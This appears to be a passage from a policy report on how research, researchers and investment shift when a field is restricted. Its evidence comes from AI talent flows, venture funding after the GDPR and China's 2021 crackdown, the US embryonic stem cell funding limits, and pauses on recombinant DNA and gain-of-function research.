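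This is no faster than the ordinary pace of emigration. About 10% of US-trained scientists leave the country within five years of their doctorate, and 25% leave within 15 years. In AI, between 20% and 30% leave within 15 years. Those averages include Americans, who probably leave less often than Chinese graduates.

Moves between employers were more common. Many of the 87 left universities for companies. By 2025, 41 worked for US companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, and another 40 were professors. Job changes within a country may therefore matter more than emigration when a restriction applies to one kind of employer, such as universities that depend on federal grants.

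Even a few emigrants can have a large effect. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who had written widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Many US start-ups now build on them.

The flow of newcomers has changed far more than the behaviour of people already in the United States. In 2019, US institutions employed or taught 59% of the NeurIPS authors in the sample, and Chinese institutions 11%. By 2022, the shares were 42% and 28%. An *Economist* analysis, summarised by Hvylya, found that a third of the conference's researchers with first degrees from China had remained there in 2019, and more than two-thirds in 2025. A count of departures from the United States misses researchers who never moved there.

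Visas, pay and compute all affect these choices. From 2018, Chinese students faced long delays in renewing US visas and proposals to ban them altogether, so many didn't know whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. Pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), though Chinese companies are narrowing the gap. US companies also have better access to the most advanced chips. Sheehan and Zhuang didn't estimate how much each factor matters. Most established researchers stayed despite the visa troubles, perhaps because pay and chips mattered more, or because many already had secure jobs and permanent residence.

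A US restriction on one line of AI development could weaken researchers' reasons to stay. A researcher who is no longer allowed to use a large cluster of chips for the work gains little from living near one, and the high pay for that speciality might disappear. The past six years, when the United States offered better conditions for advanced AI work, are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if it prohibited some of that work. Another country would still need to offer visas, salaries and enough chips to make the move worthwhile. A company with teams in several countries could arrange much of this itself by transferring its staff.

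## Where does investment go when a field becomes harder to fund?

Uncommitted money moves more easily than anything else in research and development. A company can cancel a planned investment in an afternoon, but it has to wait for visas to transfer staff abroad. If a new law makes one deal unattractive, a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, can pick another within weeks. Money already spent is much harder to move because it has turned into factories, data, software and trained teams, and investors can recover only what someone else will pay for those.

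Economists call this obstacle to moving investment asset specificity, the part of an asset's value that is lost when its owner has to put it to the next best use. A press in a car factory can shape panels for almost any vehicle, but a steel die cut for the door of one car model fits nothing else. If the die cost $500,000 and would sell for $5,000 as scrap, $495,000 of its value is specific to that car model. AI chips are more like the press, because they can train many kinds of AI model. Bitcoin mining machines do only one job, but even mining companies have reused their buildings and power connections to host AI computing.

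Asset specificity suggests that start-ups yet to raise money will be the first to lose access to funding. The owner of a highly specific asset, one worth much less in any other use, gains little by selling it and so keeps using it for as long as the law and the running costs allow. Investors who have not yet put money into a start-up can pass it over.

### Venture money after Europe's privacy law

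The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable in May 2018. It limits how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. The law made start-ups that rely on personal data more expensive and riskier to finance, though it did not close any industry.

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) summarises two studies of how investors responded to the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The studies used a difference-in-differences design on technology deals from 2014 to 2019, comparing EU start-ups with those in the United States and other countries. After May 2018, EU start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, and the gap with the rest of the world was similar. For start-ups that depended most on data, the fall was about 31%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has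 Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals by foreign investors fell by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for investors in the start-up's own country.

These are relative figures, so they don't show whether the missing money went elsewhere or stayed uninvested. Money that moved from Europe to the United States would also count twice, as displaced researchers do when they join the comparison field. That error is probably small. In the data from *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the earlier work, groups made up only of US investors closed about four times as many deals at home as in Europe. If they had moved a fifth of their European deals home, their American total would have risen by only about 5%.

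US investors seem to have moved some of their money home, since their deals rose in the United States and fell in Europe. European investors made fewer deals in both places, so there is no sign that they moved their money to the United States. They may have invested in other regions, bought other kinds of assets or invested less.

A later revision of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), has a stronger design because it compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Rounds with US investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries relative to the others. The paper also follows established US investors, controlling for how many rounds each one led or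 financed alone each quarter. These investors still led less often in the exposed industries, so they had shifted to other deals, beyond any general cut in their activity.

The 2025 draft by Jia and colleagues found that US-led funding rounds in Europe fell by about 23% for start-ups that had never raised money, and by about 16% where an earlier lead investor was putting in more. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to information, since an investor already knows a company it has backed. An investor with money at stake in a company also has a reason to keep it alive. US investors joined more rounds led by Europeans, which let them keep some money in Europe while a local partner dealt with the regulators.

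The fall in US investors' deals reached 26% in the first ten months but had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019. A ban would probably have a larger and more lasting effect, because no local partner can make a forbidden product legal. Jia, Jin and Wagman also point out that a country that invests heavily abroad can gain when another country tightens its rules, because more of its investors' money stays at home. That gives each government a reason to keep its rules loose, even if all would prefer strict rules everywhere.

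### China's crackdown of 2021

In July 2021 the Chinese government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, and barred them from raising money on the stock market. It was also tightening its control over consumer internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The government wanted investment to go to "hard tech", such as semiconductors, new materials and aircraft, as Fortune (2021) reported.

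The effect on tutoring staff was immediate. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people that year, according to its founder, Yu Minhong. The company later had some of its remaining teachers sell farm produce in live online broadcasts, which used their presentation skills but little of their subject knowledge.

At first, venture investors panicked and stopped investing, according to South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*. Then they turned to chips, robotics and business software. Over the whole of 2021, venture investment in China rose from $86.7 billion to a record $130.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm Preqin reported by TechNode (2022).

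Much of the move to hard tech began before the government made the internet less attractive to investors. It took off in 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American technology, according to The Japan Times (2022). Chinese semiconductor companies received more than 140 billion yuan ($22 billion) in 2020, five times as much as the year before, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021). Nobody has separated the effect of this earlier shift from that of the government's actions. The Japan Times also reports that, with fewer sectors that seemed safe, funds competed for the same deals and pushed up valuations, and investors joked about start-ups that had nothing to show but a PowerPoint presentation.

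The record didn't last, either. MacroPolo (2024), a research group that studied China's economy, examined more than 5,600 deals by the country's top 40 private venture firms between 2020 and 2023. After the crackdown, the number of deals fell by 46% and their value by 54%, although a larger share of the remaining money went to hard tech. Foreign venture investment in Chinese companies fell from $67 billion in 2021 to $19 billion in 2023, while domestic investment held steady, according to Digital Watch's *China's govt push boosts VC investments in AI and semiconductors*. Tension with the United States and the difficulty of selling stakes also drove foreign investors away, so the crackdown accounts for only part of that drop. Still, hard tech could gain a larger share after 2021 while a good deal of money left Chinese start-ups altogether.

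### Did pressure on trading push High-Flyer into AI?

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares with computer models. According to a popular account, pressure on the trading business drove the firm into AI. If so, it would be an example of a restriction in one industry pushing investment into another. The Wire China (2025) notes that Chinese companies often change industry to suit Beijing's preferences.

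The dates don't support the strongest form of that account. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started DeepSeek in 2023, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). High-Flyer's funds reached 100 billion yuan in 2021, so he began buying chips when the trading business was very large. China's stock exchanges took their best-known action against computer-driven funds in February 2024, after DeepSeek was founded.

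Liang, who studied electronic engineering according to The Edge Singapore, gave a different reason in a May 2023 interview, translated as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said the firm wanted to do this work and was able to. Founders of other such funds also told Caixin Global (2025) that AI was a natural step from trading research, which already needs mathematicians and a lot of computing. These accounts don't rule out pressure, because founders have reasons to present a move as a choice. Whatever the motive, it is documented that the trading firm used its profits, chips and engineers to enter a neighbouring field. The move was cheap because little of what the firm owned was specific to trading.

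### How prices steer research

Venture deals show where investors put their money, but not how established companies spend their research budgets. Economists study this using the idea of "directed technical change", which holds that prices and policies influence which technologies people invent as well as how many.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied how fuel prices affect invention in the car industry, using data on 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005. They called patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean" and patents on combustion engines "dirty". To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and car makers sell in different mixes of countries. Aghion and colleagues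 therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, based on where it had sought patents before 1986. If a firm had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices got twice the weight of German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Electricity prices had the opposite effect, so general concern about the climate is less likely to explain the result.

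These percentages apply to groups of different sizes. The average firm in the sample filed nearly three times as many dirty patents as clean ones, so for that firm a price rise added only about six clean patents for every ten dirty ones it removed. By 2005 clean patents had grown to 60% of the number of dirty ones, and at that ratio the same percentages would have produced about one new clean patent for each dirty one lost. This calculation is rough, and patents don't measure spending, but it suggests that a field absorbs displaced research better when it is already large.

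Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep inventing in the areas where they already hold patents. A firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents went on to file 5.6% more dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. Companies that specialise in the restricted line would therefore have the most to change and the least experience of anything else. Higher fuel prices also didn't significantly reduce patents that make combustion engines more efficient. Such work counts as spillback because it still improves the old technology, and people may respond to the better efficiency by buying larger cars.

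### Does money for one line come out of another?

A fuel tax makes one kind of research less profitable. Whether projects compete for a fixed budget, so that closing one would automatically free money for others, is a separate question. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) studied the reverse case: what companies cut when they spend more on energy research.

Popp and Newell first looked at whole industries. When energy research grew across the US economy, industries that did little of it didn't cut their own research. Industries that did a lot of it didn't increase their total research budgets to match, which suggests that they took the money from other projects. Popp and Newell were less sure of this second result, because it changed little when they moved the cutoff between the two groups.

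They then looked at individual companies, using patents as a stand-in for research effort. In alternative energy companies, each additional alternative energy patent was associated with one fewer patent of another kind. Popp explains in a summary of the study that the decline at 12 oil refiners was mostly in refining and drilling patents. In car companies, clean energy patents had no significant effect on the number of other patents.

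Popp and Newell think the difference comes from access to money. The alternative energy companies patented more when their sales rose, which suggests that a lack of cash limited their research. If one of their projects were forbidden, they would probably spend the money on their next best idea. The car companies showed no such limit, so their other projects wouldn't need the money freed by a ban, and it could just as easily go to shareholders. Both inferences assume that budgets behave the same way when a project closes as when one opens, which the study didn't test.

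### More money, the same researchers

Funders who redirect money also need people to hire. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so the number available hardly responds to pay in the short run. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data and found that extra government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who worked on defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay more for the same people, so they did less research of their own.

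Suppose a field spends $100 million on 500 researchers at $200,000 each. Its budget rises by 10%, and competition for staff raises pay by 6%. The field can now afford about 519 researchers, so a 10% larger budget pays for less than 4% more researchers.

A restriction, unlike a subsidy, releases researchers as well as money. Pay need not rise if both move to the same field at the same speed, but money moves faster. Investors can switch within weeks, while Myers's work on NIH grants suggests that scientists need a lot of extra funding to take up a distant subject. For the first year or two, then, money leaving a closed line would partly bid up the pay of people already working in the open ones, and estimates of redirection based on budgets alone would overstate how much work has moved. Much AI spending goes on chips instead of salaries, but chips are also slow to produce, so a sudden rise in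 demand would raise their price too.

### If one line of AI closed

AI companies now receive a large share of the world's venture capital, though estimates depend on what counts as an AI company. The data company CB Insights, in *State of Venture* (2026), counted $226 billion in 2025, or 48% of a global total of $469 billion. The consulting firm Bain, in *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), put the share at just over a quarter for the same year, up from 7% in 2023.

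AI's share of venture funding then jumped to 81% in the first quarter of 2026, when AI companies raised $239 billion of the $297 billion total, according to figures from the data provider Crunchbase reproduced in CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026). OpenAI ($120 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion), xAI ($20 billion) and the self-driving car company Waymo ($16 billion) together raised $186 billion of that. Without those four deals, AI's share would have been about 48%.

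Suppose a rule had then stopped companies from training larger general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies most exposed to it, raised $170 billion that quarter, while all other AI companies together raised $69 billion. To keep the same amount in AI, investors would have had to move that $170 billion to the other companies, adding about two and a half times what those companies were already raising. China's experience in 2021 suggests that when investors have too much money for too few acceptable deals, valuations rise, weak companies get funded, and total investment later falls.

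The money that these developers had already raised would mostly stay in AI, because they already hold it and their chips can do other AI work. They would probably spend it on running and selling existing models, making them cheaper and building products around them, though some of it would end up supporting the training of larger models. Future funding rounds are less certain. Investors pay high prices for these companies partly because they expect better models, so some would turn to robotics, chips or AI products, and others would leave venture capital for shares, bonds or property. If only one country had the rule, the European evidence suggests that some would back developers elsewhere. Investors would also have less money to move because of losses on their existing stakes, which a later section covers.

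Closing a small line, such as voice-cloning software, would force almost no investment out of AI. The sums involved would be tiny next to the rest of the field, and a fund that had planned to back a voice-cloning company could put the money into speech recognition instead.

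## What happened when the United States limited funding for embryonic stem cell research?

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and the limit lasted until March 2009. These cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists take them from embryos a few days old, which destroys the embryos. Because the limit covered one field in one country, several teams have been able to compare American output with that of other countries and neighbouring fields. Their results seem to conflict. One estimate puts American output 35% to 40% below what it would otherwise have been, while another finds no overall loss.

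### What the rule allowed

In 1998, James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had isolated the first human embryonic stem cells. The company Geron had paid for the work because Congress had barred federal health money from research that destroys embryos since 1996. In August 2000 the NIH, under President Bill Clinton, decided it could still fund studies of cells that others had extracted without federal money. It invited applications, but the Bush administration stopped the process before the NIH awarded any grants.

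Bush's rule allowed federal funding for research on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed on the day he announced it. The lines had to come from surplus fertility-treatment embryos, donated with consent and without payment. Federal money could not be used to make new lines or to study lines made later. Private, state and local money could still legally fund both.

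Laboratories that used both federal and non-federal money had to keep the two apart. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes groups building duplicate laboratories so that no federal money supported work on newer lines. The NIH first listed 78 eligible lines, but many turned out to be unavailable or unsuitable, which left scientists with 21 that were harder to work with than newer lines. However, as *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* notes, scientists around the world did most of their work with a few lines, above all Thomson's, so many Americans would probably have chosen an eligible line anyway.

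The federal government had never paid for research on embryonic stem cells before, so Bush's rule was more generous than past practice but stricter than Clinton's plan. Calling it a restriction means comparing it with what scientists had expected in 2000.

### Two measures of American output

Furman and colleagues started with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that a June 2001 NIH report had listed as seminal. They compared these with 51 leading papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing individual genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998. They counted the papers citing each group every year, separating those whose corresponding author worked in the United States from the rest.

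The estimate adds a comparison between research fields to the usual difference-in-differences. As a hypothetical example, suppose American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells before the funding limits. Afterwards, foreign scientists publish 200 a year in each field, while Americans publish 170 on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. American output is now 85% of foreign output on RNA interference and 50% on stem cells. Since 50 is 41% lower than 85, the estimated effect in this example is a 41% loss of American stem cell papers.

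Furman and colleagues found an average loss of 41% for 2002 to 2007, but it shrank from 59% in 2002–2003 to 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss was already 51% in 2001, although most of that year's papers had been published or were on their way to publication before Bush announced the limits. They attribute that early fall to uncertainty about funding after the 2000 presidential election.

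Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of citations to early papers. They found 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010 and credited each one to every country where an author worked. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference, compared with 31% in other stem cell research since 1980. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The table gives their figures, but for other stem cell research it includes only papers since 1999.

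| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, out of a total of 1,847. If Americans wrote about 14 of those 42, and would have written twice as many without the rule, their share of the total would have been about 34.5% instead of 34%. The large early loss that Furman and colleagues measured could therefore have happened without noticeably changing the American share of the total.

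The studies also count different things. A paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using any embryonic cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells, and found that the American share was steady, at 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. These figures don't rule out a fall before 2002, but they suggest that American laboratories kept up with a fast-growing field.

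The American share also looks high partly because countries with constrained policies published so little. Compared with the flexible countries alone, American output was 63% as large in embryonic stem cells, 67% in other stem cell research and 92% in RNA interference. American output on embryonic stem cells was therefore about 7% lower than expected when judged against other stem cell research, and 31% lower when judged against RNA interference. The second figure is close to the 29% shortfall that Furman and colleagues estimated for 2004 to 2007. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded shares, but it shows that the two studies' results differ more because of the field used for comparison than because of their data on American publications.

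Both comparison fields have flaws. Löser and colleagues object that RNA interference needs only ordinary laboratory skills, whereas embryonic stem cells are rare and hard to keep alive. RNA interference may therefore have suited the large American research workforce better, in which case the comparison exaggerates the loss. Furman and colleagues avoided using other stem cell research as their main comparison because scientists could easily switch into it, which would also make the loss look larger. Yet when they tried this comparison, American output was unusually low only in 2002 and 2003. Either few scientists switched, or American work on other stem cells slowed down as well.

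All these figures are relative to foreign output, which the rule may also have affected. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which scientists described American reluctance as a chance to make their mark. If foreign scientists worked harder for that reason, the gap between American and foreign output overstates what the United States lost.

### Making new cell lines

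*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by type of research. The American share of papers on deriving new stem cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. Over the same periods, the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other types, such as nerve or heart cells, rose from 25% to 32% and then 33%.

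The numbers behind the fall are small. American scientists contributed to two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If they had been as active in derivation as in the rest of the field, they would have contributed to about 11 in the second period. Moon and Cho calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Four of the five second-period papers had foreign co-authors, so entirely American teams produced only one in four years.

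Bush's rule was not solely responsible, because the 1996 law had already barred the use of federal money to make new lines, and Clinton's plan would not have changed that. Bush's rule also barred the use of federal money to study new lines, which made them less useful to produce. Work on turning the cells into other types grew, which is consistent with scientists moving to research the government would fund. But Moon and Cho didn't follow individual scientists, so the growth may have come from people who had never planned to make new lines.

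### Who replaced the federal money?

Harvard University founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had received about $50 million from donors. Universities with that kind of private funding could get by until the federal limits ended. Furman and colleagues found that output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Over the whole period, the loss in output was about 33% at the top universities and 46% elsewhere.

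States committed much more money than the federal government, especially through California's $3 billion programme, which voters approved in 2004 as Proposition 71. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million for the field in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on it in 2008.

State money arrived too late to start the recovery in American embryonic stem cell research. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005, and by 2007 laboratories had received only a limited part of the money states had approved. American output had begun to recover in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for the initial recovery. The effect of state money appeared later. Publication trends were similar in states with and without such funding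 until about 2007. Publications then rose in the states that had started paying in 2005–2006 and fell in those that never paid. California ended up with 30% of American publications and Massachusetts with 12%. Both already had strong universities, but that alone wouldn't explain why the trends diverged when they did.

Few scientists moved abroad, despite what they had told surveys, but they could move part of a project by working with collaborators already there. Furman and colleagues found that papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell below expectation only in 2001, while papers by all-American teams stayed below it for longer. This is good evidence that collaboration softened the rule's effect.

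Other evidence on this point, from international collaborations, is weaker than it looks because Americans may simply have worked with whoever was doing the research. Vakili and colleagues found that American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. But flexible countries also published about 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the other fields.

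### Countries that restricted the research itself

Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan, as constrained by law or, in some cases, by cultural norms. Typically, these countries banned research on human embryonic stem cells but allowed work on other stem cells. They produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% of papers on RNA interference. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was therefore 56% to 61% lower than their share in the two comparison fields, while the American share was no lower.

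Germany is the most useful comparison. Like the United States, it allowed research on existing stem cell lines, but it banned making new ones regardless of who paid. German scientists wrote 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers, about half their share in the other two fields. This suggests that a legal limit reduces research more than a funding limit does.

Public attitudes could explain some of the gap. A country where many people object to destroying embryos is more likely to pass a strict law, and its scientists may also avoid the research by choice. Classifying Japan as constrained is also debatable, since Moon and Cho count it as permissive. But the gap remains without Japan, with the constrained group's share at about 7%, against roughly 19% and 15% in the comparison fields. Löser and colleagues report that German output grew between 2007 and 2011 despite one of the strictest policies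 in the world.

The flexible countries' 54% share can't show whether the work relocated to them. Starting from the shares for other stem cells, if constrained countries had published two-thirds less while everyone else carried on as before, the constrained share would have fallen from 28% to about 11%, while the flexible share would have risen from 43% to 53% and the American share from 29% to 36%. Those figures are very close to the real ones, even though the calculation assumes that no country took over any of the lost work. The legal limits may have reduced the world's total output, or other countries may have filled the gap. Telling which happened would require an estimate of how many papers the world would have published without the laws.

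### Company projects

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, studied whether a limit on university funding also affected companies developing treatments from living cells. In 2002, American companies started 26 such projects and foreign companies started 5. In 2005, American companies started 10 and foreign companies started 24. American companies were ahead again by 2006.

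American projects that began in 2001–2003 also failed more often than projects elsewhere (92% versus 85%), although failure rates had been similar before. The difference amounts to about four of the 52 American projects. It was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of Huang and Jong's three models of all the projects, the one with the most controls. American universities' share of licensing and other deals in the field fell from 16% to 10% over 2001–2003 and then recovered, but it had already fallen from 34% before 1998.

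The timing makes it doubtful that all this was damage from the funding limit spreading beyond embryonic cells, as Huang and Jong interpret it. American companies were still far ahead in 2002, and the reversal came in 2005, after California had approved its $3 billion. Huang and Jong credit the states' programmes with the recovery, but those programmes had barely begun to pay grants by 2006. They could have raised investors' hopes by then, but were unlikely to have produced treatments ready for trials. In addition, about 37% of the American projects used cells from the patients themselves, which the rule didn't restrict. A downturn in American biotechnology for some other reason would produce much the same pattern.

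### Did the limits speed up the search for a substitute?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and made some of them behave like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and another at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, doesn't require an embryo.

In *Benefits of the stem cell ban*, Loike and Fischbach, two bioethicists at Columbia University, argue that Bush's limit and the debate around it accelerated such inventions. They concede that it is hard to establish whether the discoveries would have come as quickly without the limit. They offer no comparison that would settle this, so their claim is a plausible opinion.

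The history gives limited support to the idea that the funding limits led scientists to a substitute for embryonic stem cells. The first breakthrough, in mice, came from Yamanaka's group in Japan, where the American rule didn't apply. Bush ordered federal support for methods that spare embryos only in June 2007, a year after the mouse result. Yamanaka's group had also found its candidate genes by studying mouse embryos, so a restriction broad enough to stop all embryo research might have delayed the substitute.

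Löser and colleagues' counts give some support to the claim that the funding limits pushed American scientists toward reprogrammed cells. American groups wrote 67% of the papers on these cells in 2008, a far larger share than they had in embryonic stem cell research. Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, which had permissive rules and had been prominent in embryonic stem cell research, played little part in the work on reprogrammed cells. Their scientists could already work freely with embryonic cells, so they may have had less reason to look for an alternative. But the limits may not explain the American lead. One of the two groups that first reprogrammed human cells was American, and American scientists also had a large early lead in RNA interference, where they faced no comparable restriction.

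Reprogrammed cells also appealed to scientists because they can be made from a patient's own skin, which might avoid rejection after a transplant. Work on them kept growing sharply through 2011, two years after President Barack Obama lifted the limit, which suggests that scientists did not want them only as a way around the rule. By June 2024, according to *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies*, a search of two trial registers returned 164 results for reprogrammed cells and 73 for embryonic ones.

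At first, many scientists who took up reprogrammed cells still needed the restricted embryonic cells. About three-quarters of the papers on reprogrammed cells up to 2011 also used embryonic cells, often just to check that the two behaved alike.

How far other cells can replace embryonic stem cells is an open question again. In January the NIH (2026) stopped accepting new embryonic lines for its list of lines eligible for federal funding and asked for comments on reducing scientists' reliance on the cells. In April the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology urged the agency to lift the pause (Randolph, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, 2026).

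## What happened when other lines of biology were paused, licensed or banned?

American stem cell research recovered partly because Bush's limit on federal funding left donors, states and foreign partners free to pay for it. Biologists in other fields have faced different restrictions. In 1974 they agreed among themselves to pause a class of genetic experiments. The US government withheld money from some research on dangerous viruses in 2014, and from work on a wider range of pathogens in 2025. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001 it has strictly controlled who may handle possible bioweapons. European governments have approved almost no genetically modified crops for farmers since 1998. Genetic engineering boomed within a few years of the 1974 pause, while Europe lost much of its crop biotechnology industry.

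### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and let bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying the wrong genes could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that copied DNA from animal viruses in bacteria.

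The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

The pause lasted about seven months, so it displaced almost nobody. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that could had enough permitted work to keep their staff until the pause ended.

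The guidelines shifted more work to other places and methods than the pause did. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria, which the guidelines allowed only at the highest level of containment. The team flew to England to use a military laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined the experiment. Its rivals, the start-up Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California, built the gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human tissue, and the guidelines were far less strict about synthetic DNA. They succeeded that year, and the insulin went on sale in 1982.

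The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of the 1970s, as the feared accidents failed to happen, and the field grew very fast. That growth doesn't prove that caution caused no delay, since the field might have grown a little sooner without it. But the pause itself lasted only seven months, which limits the delay it could have caused. The guidelines are still in place after nearly 50 years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

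### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017

In 2011 two NIH-funded projects brought the term "gain-of-function" into public debate by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. The outcry led flu researchers to pause such work voluntarily for a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped releasing new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit in mammals.

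The number of projects was small from the start. The NIH first identified 18 and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether the pause applied to their work, according to HHS, the US health department. The count later rose to 21, but the agency let 10 continue, so 11 stopped. Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina, which had already begun combining parts of bat and SARS viruses, was one that kept going.

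Other projects avoided the pause because officials decided that it didn't cover them. In 2016 NIH managers flagged a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that worked with scientists in Wuhan, to insert fragments of bat coronaviruses into MERS virus and test whether the resulting viruses could infect human cells. A committee decided that the pause did not apply, according to emails published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The pause therefore stopped much less work than its wording suggests.

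Eleven projects are too few for publication counts like those economists made for stem cells. During the pause, the scientists could still study how flu viruses evolve in the wild, develop vaccines or do other work on the same viruses. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal. By 2019 it had approved new experiments by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, whose ferret studies had started the dispute. These two, the best-known of the scientists, had evidently kept their interest in the restricted work.

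The new review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, Reason (2025) reports. It may have seen so few because funding agencies chose which proposals to refer, or because some scientists stopped proposing such work, a lasting effect that the panel's record couldn't show. There is also no agreed measure of what the world lost or gained. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no broad agreement on how far this research had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

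### The 2025 order

The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, but the executive order of May 2025 applied to any pathogen, and the NIH suspended more than 40 awards. In a letter to the White House, NIH deputy director Matthew Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis research shows how broadly the definition was applied. Treatment Action Group counted 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, 12 of them listed because the research might make the bacterium resistant to drugs or harder to detect. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that already let the bacterium survive treatment. NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies safe before Memoli added them to the list. Treatment Action Group campaigns for this research and wants the funding restored, but its account of how the list grew relies on *Washington Post* reporting.

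The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Borderline projects can still get funding if an independent body recommends them. Their plans must include any changes needed to keep the experiments outside the ban, so the policy redirects some projects by design.

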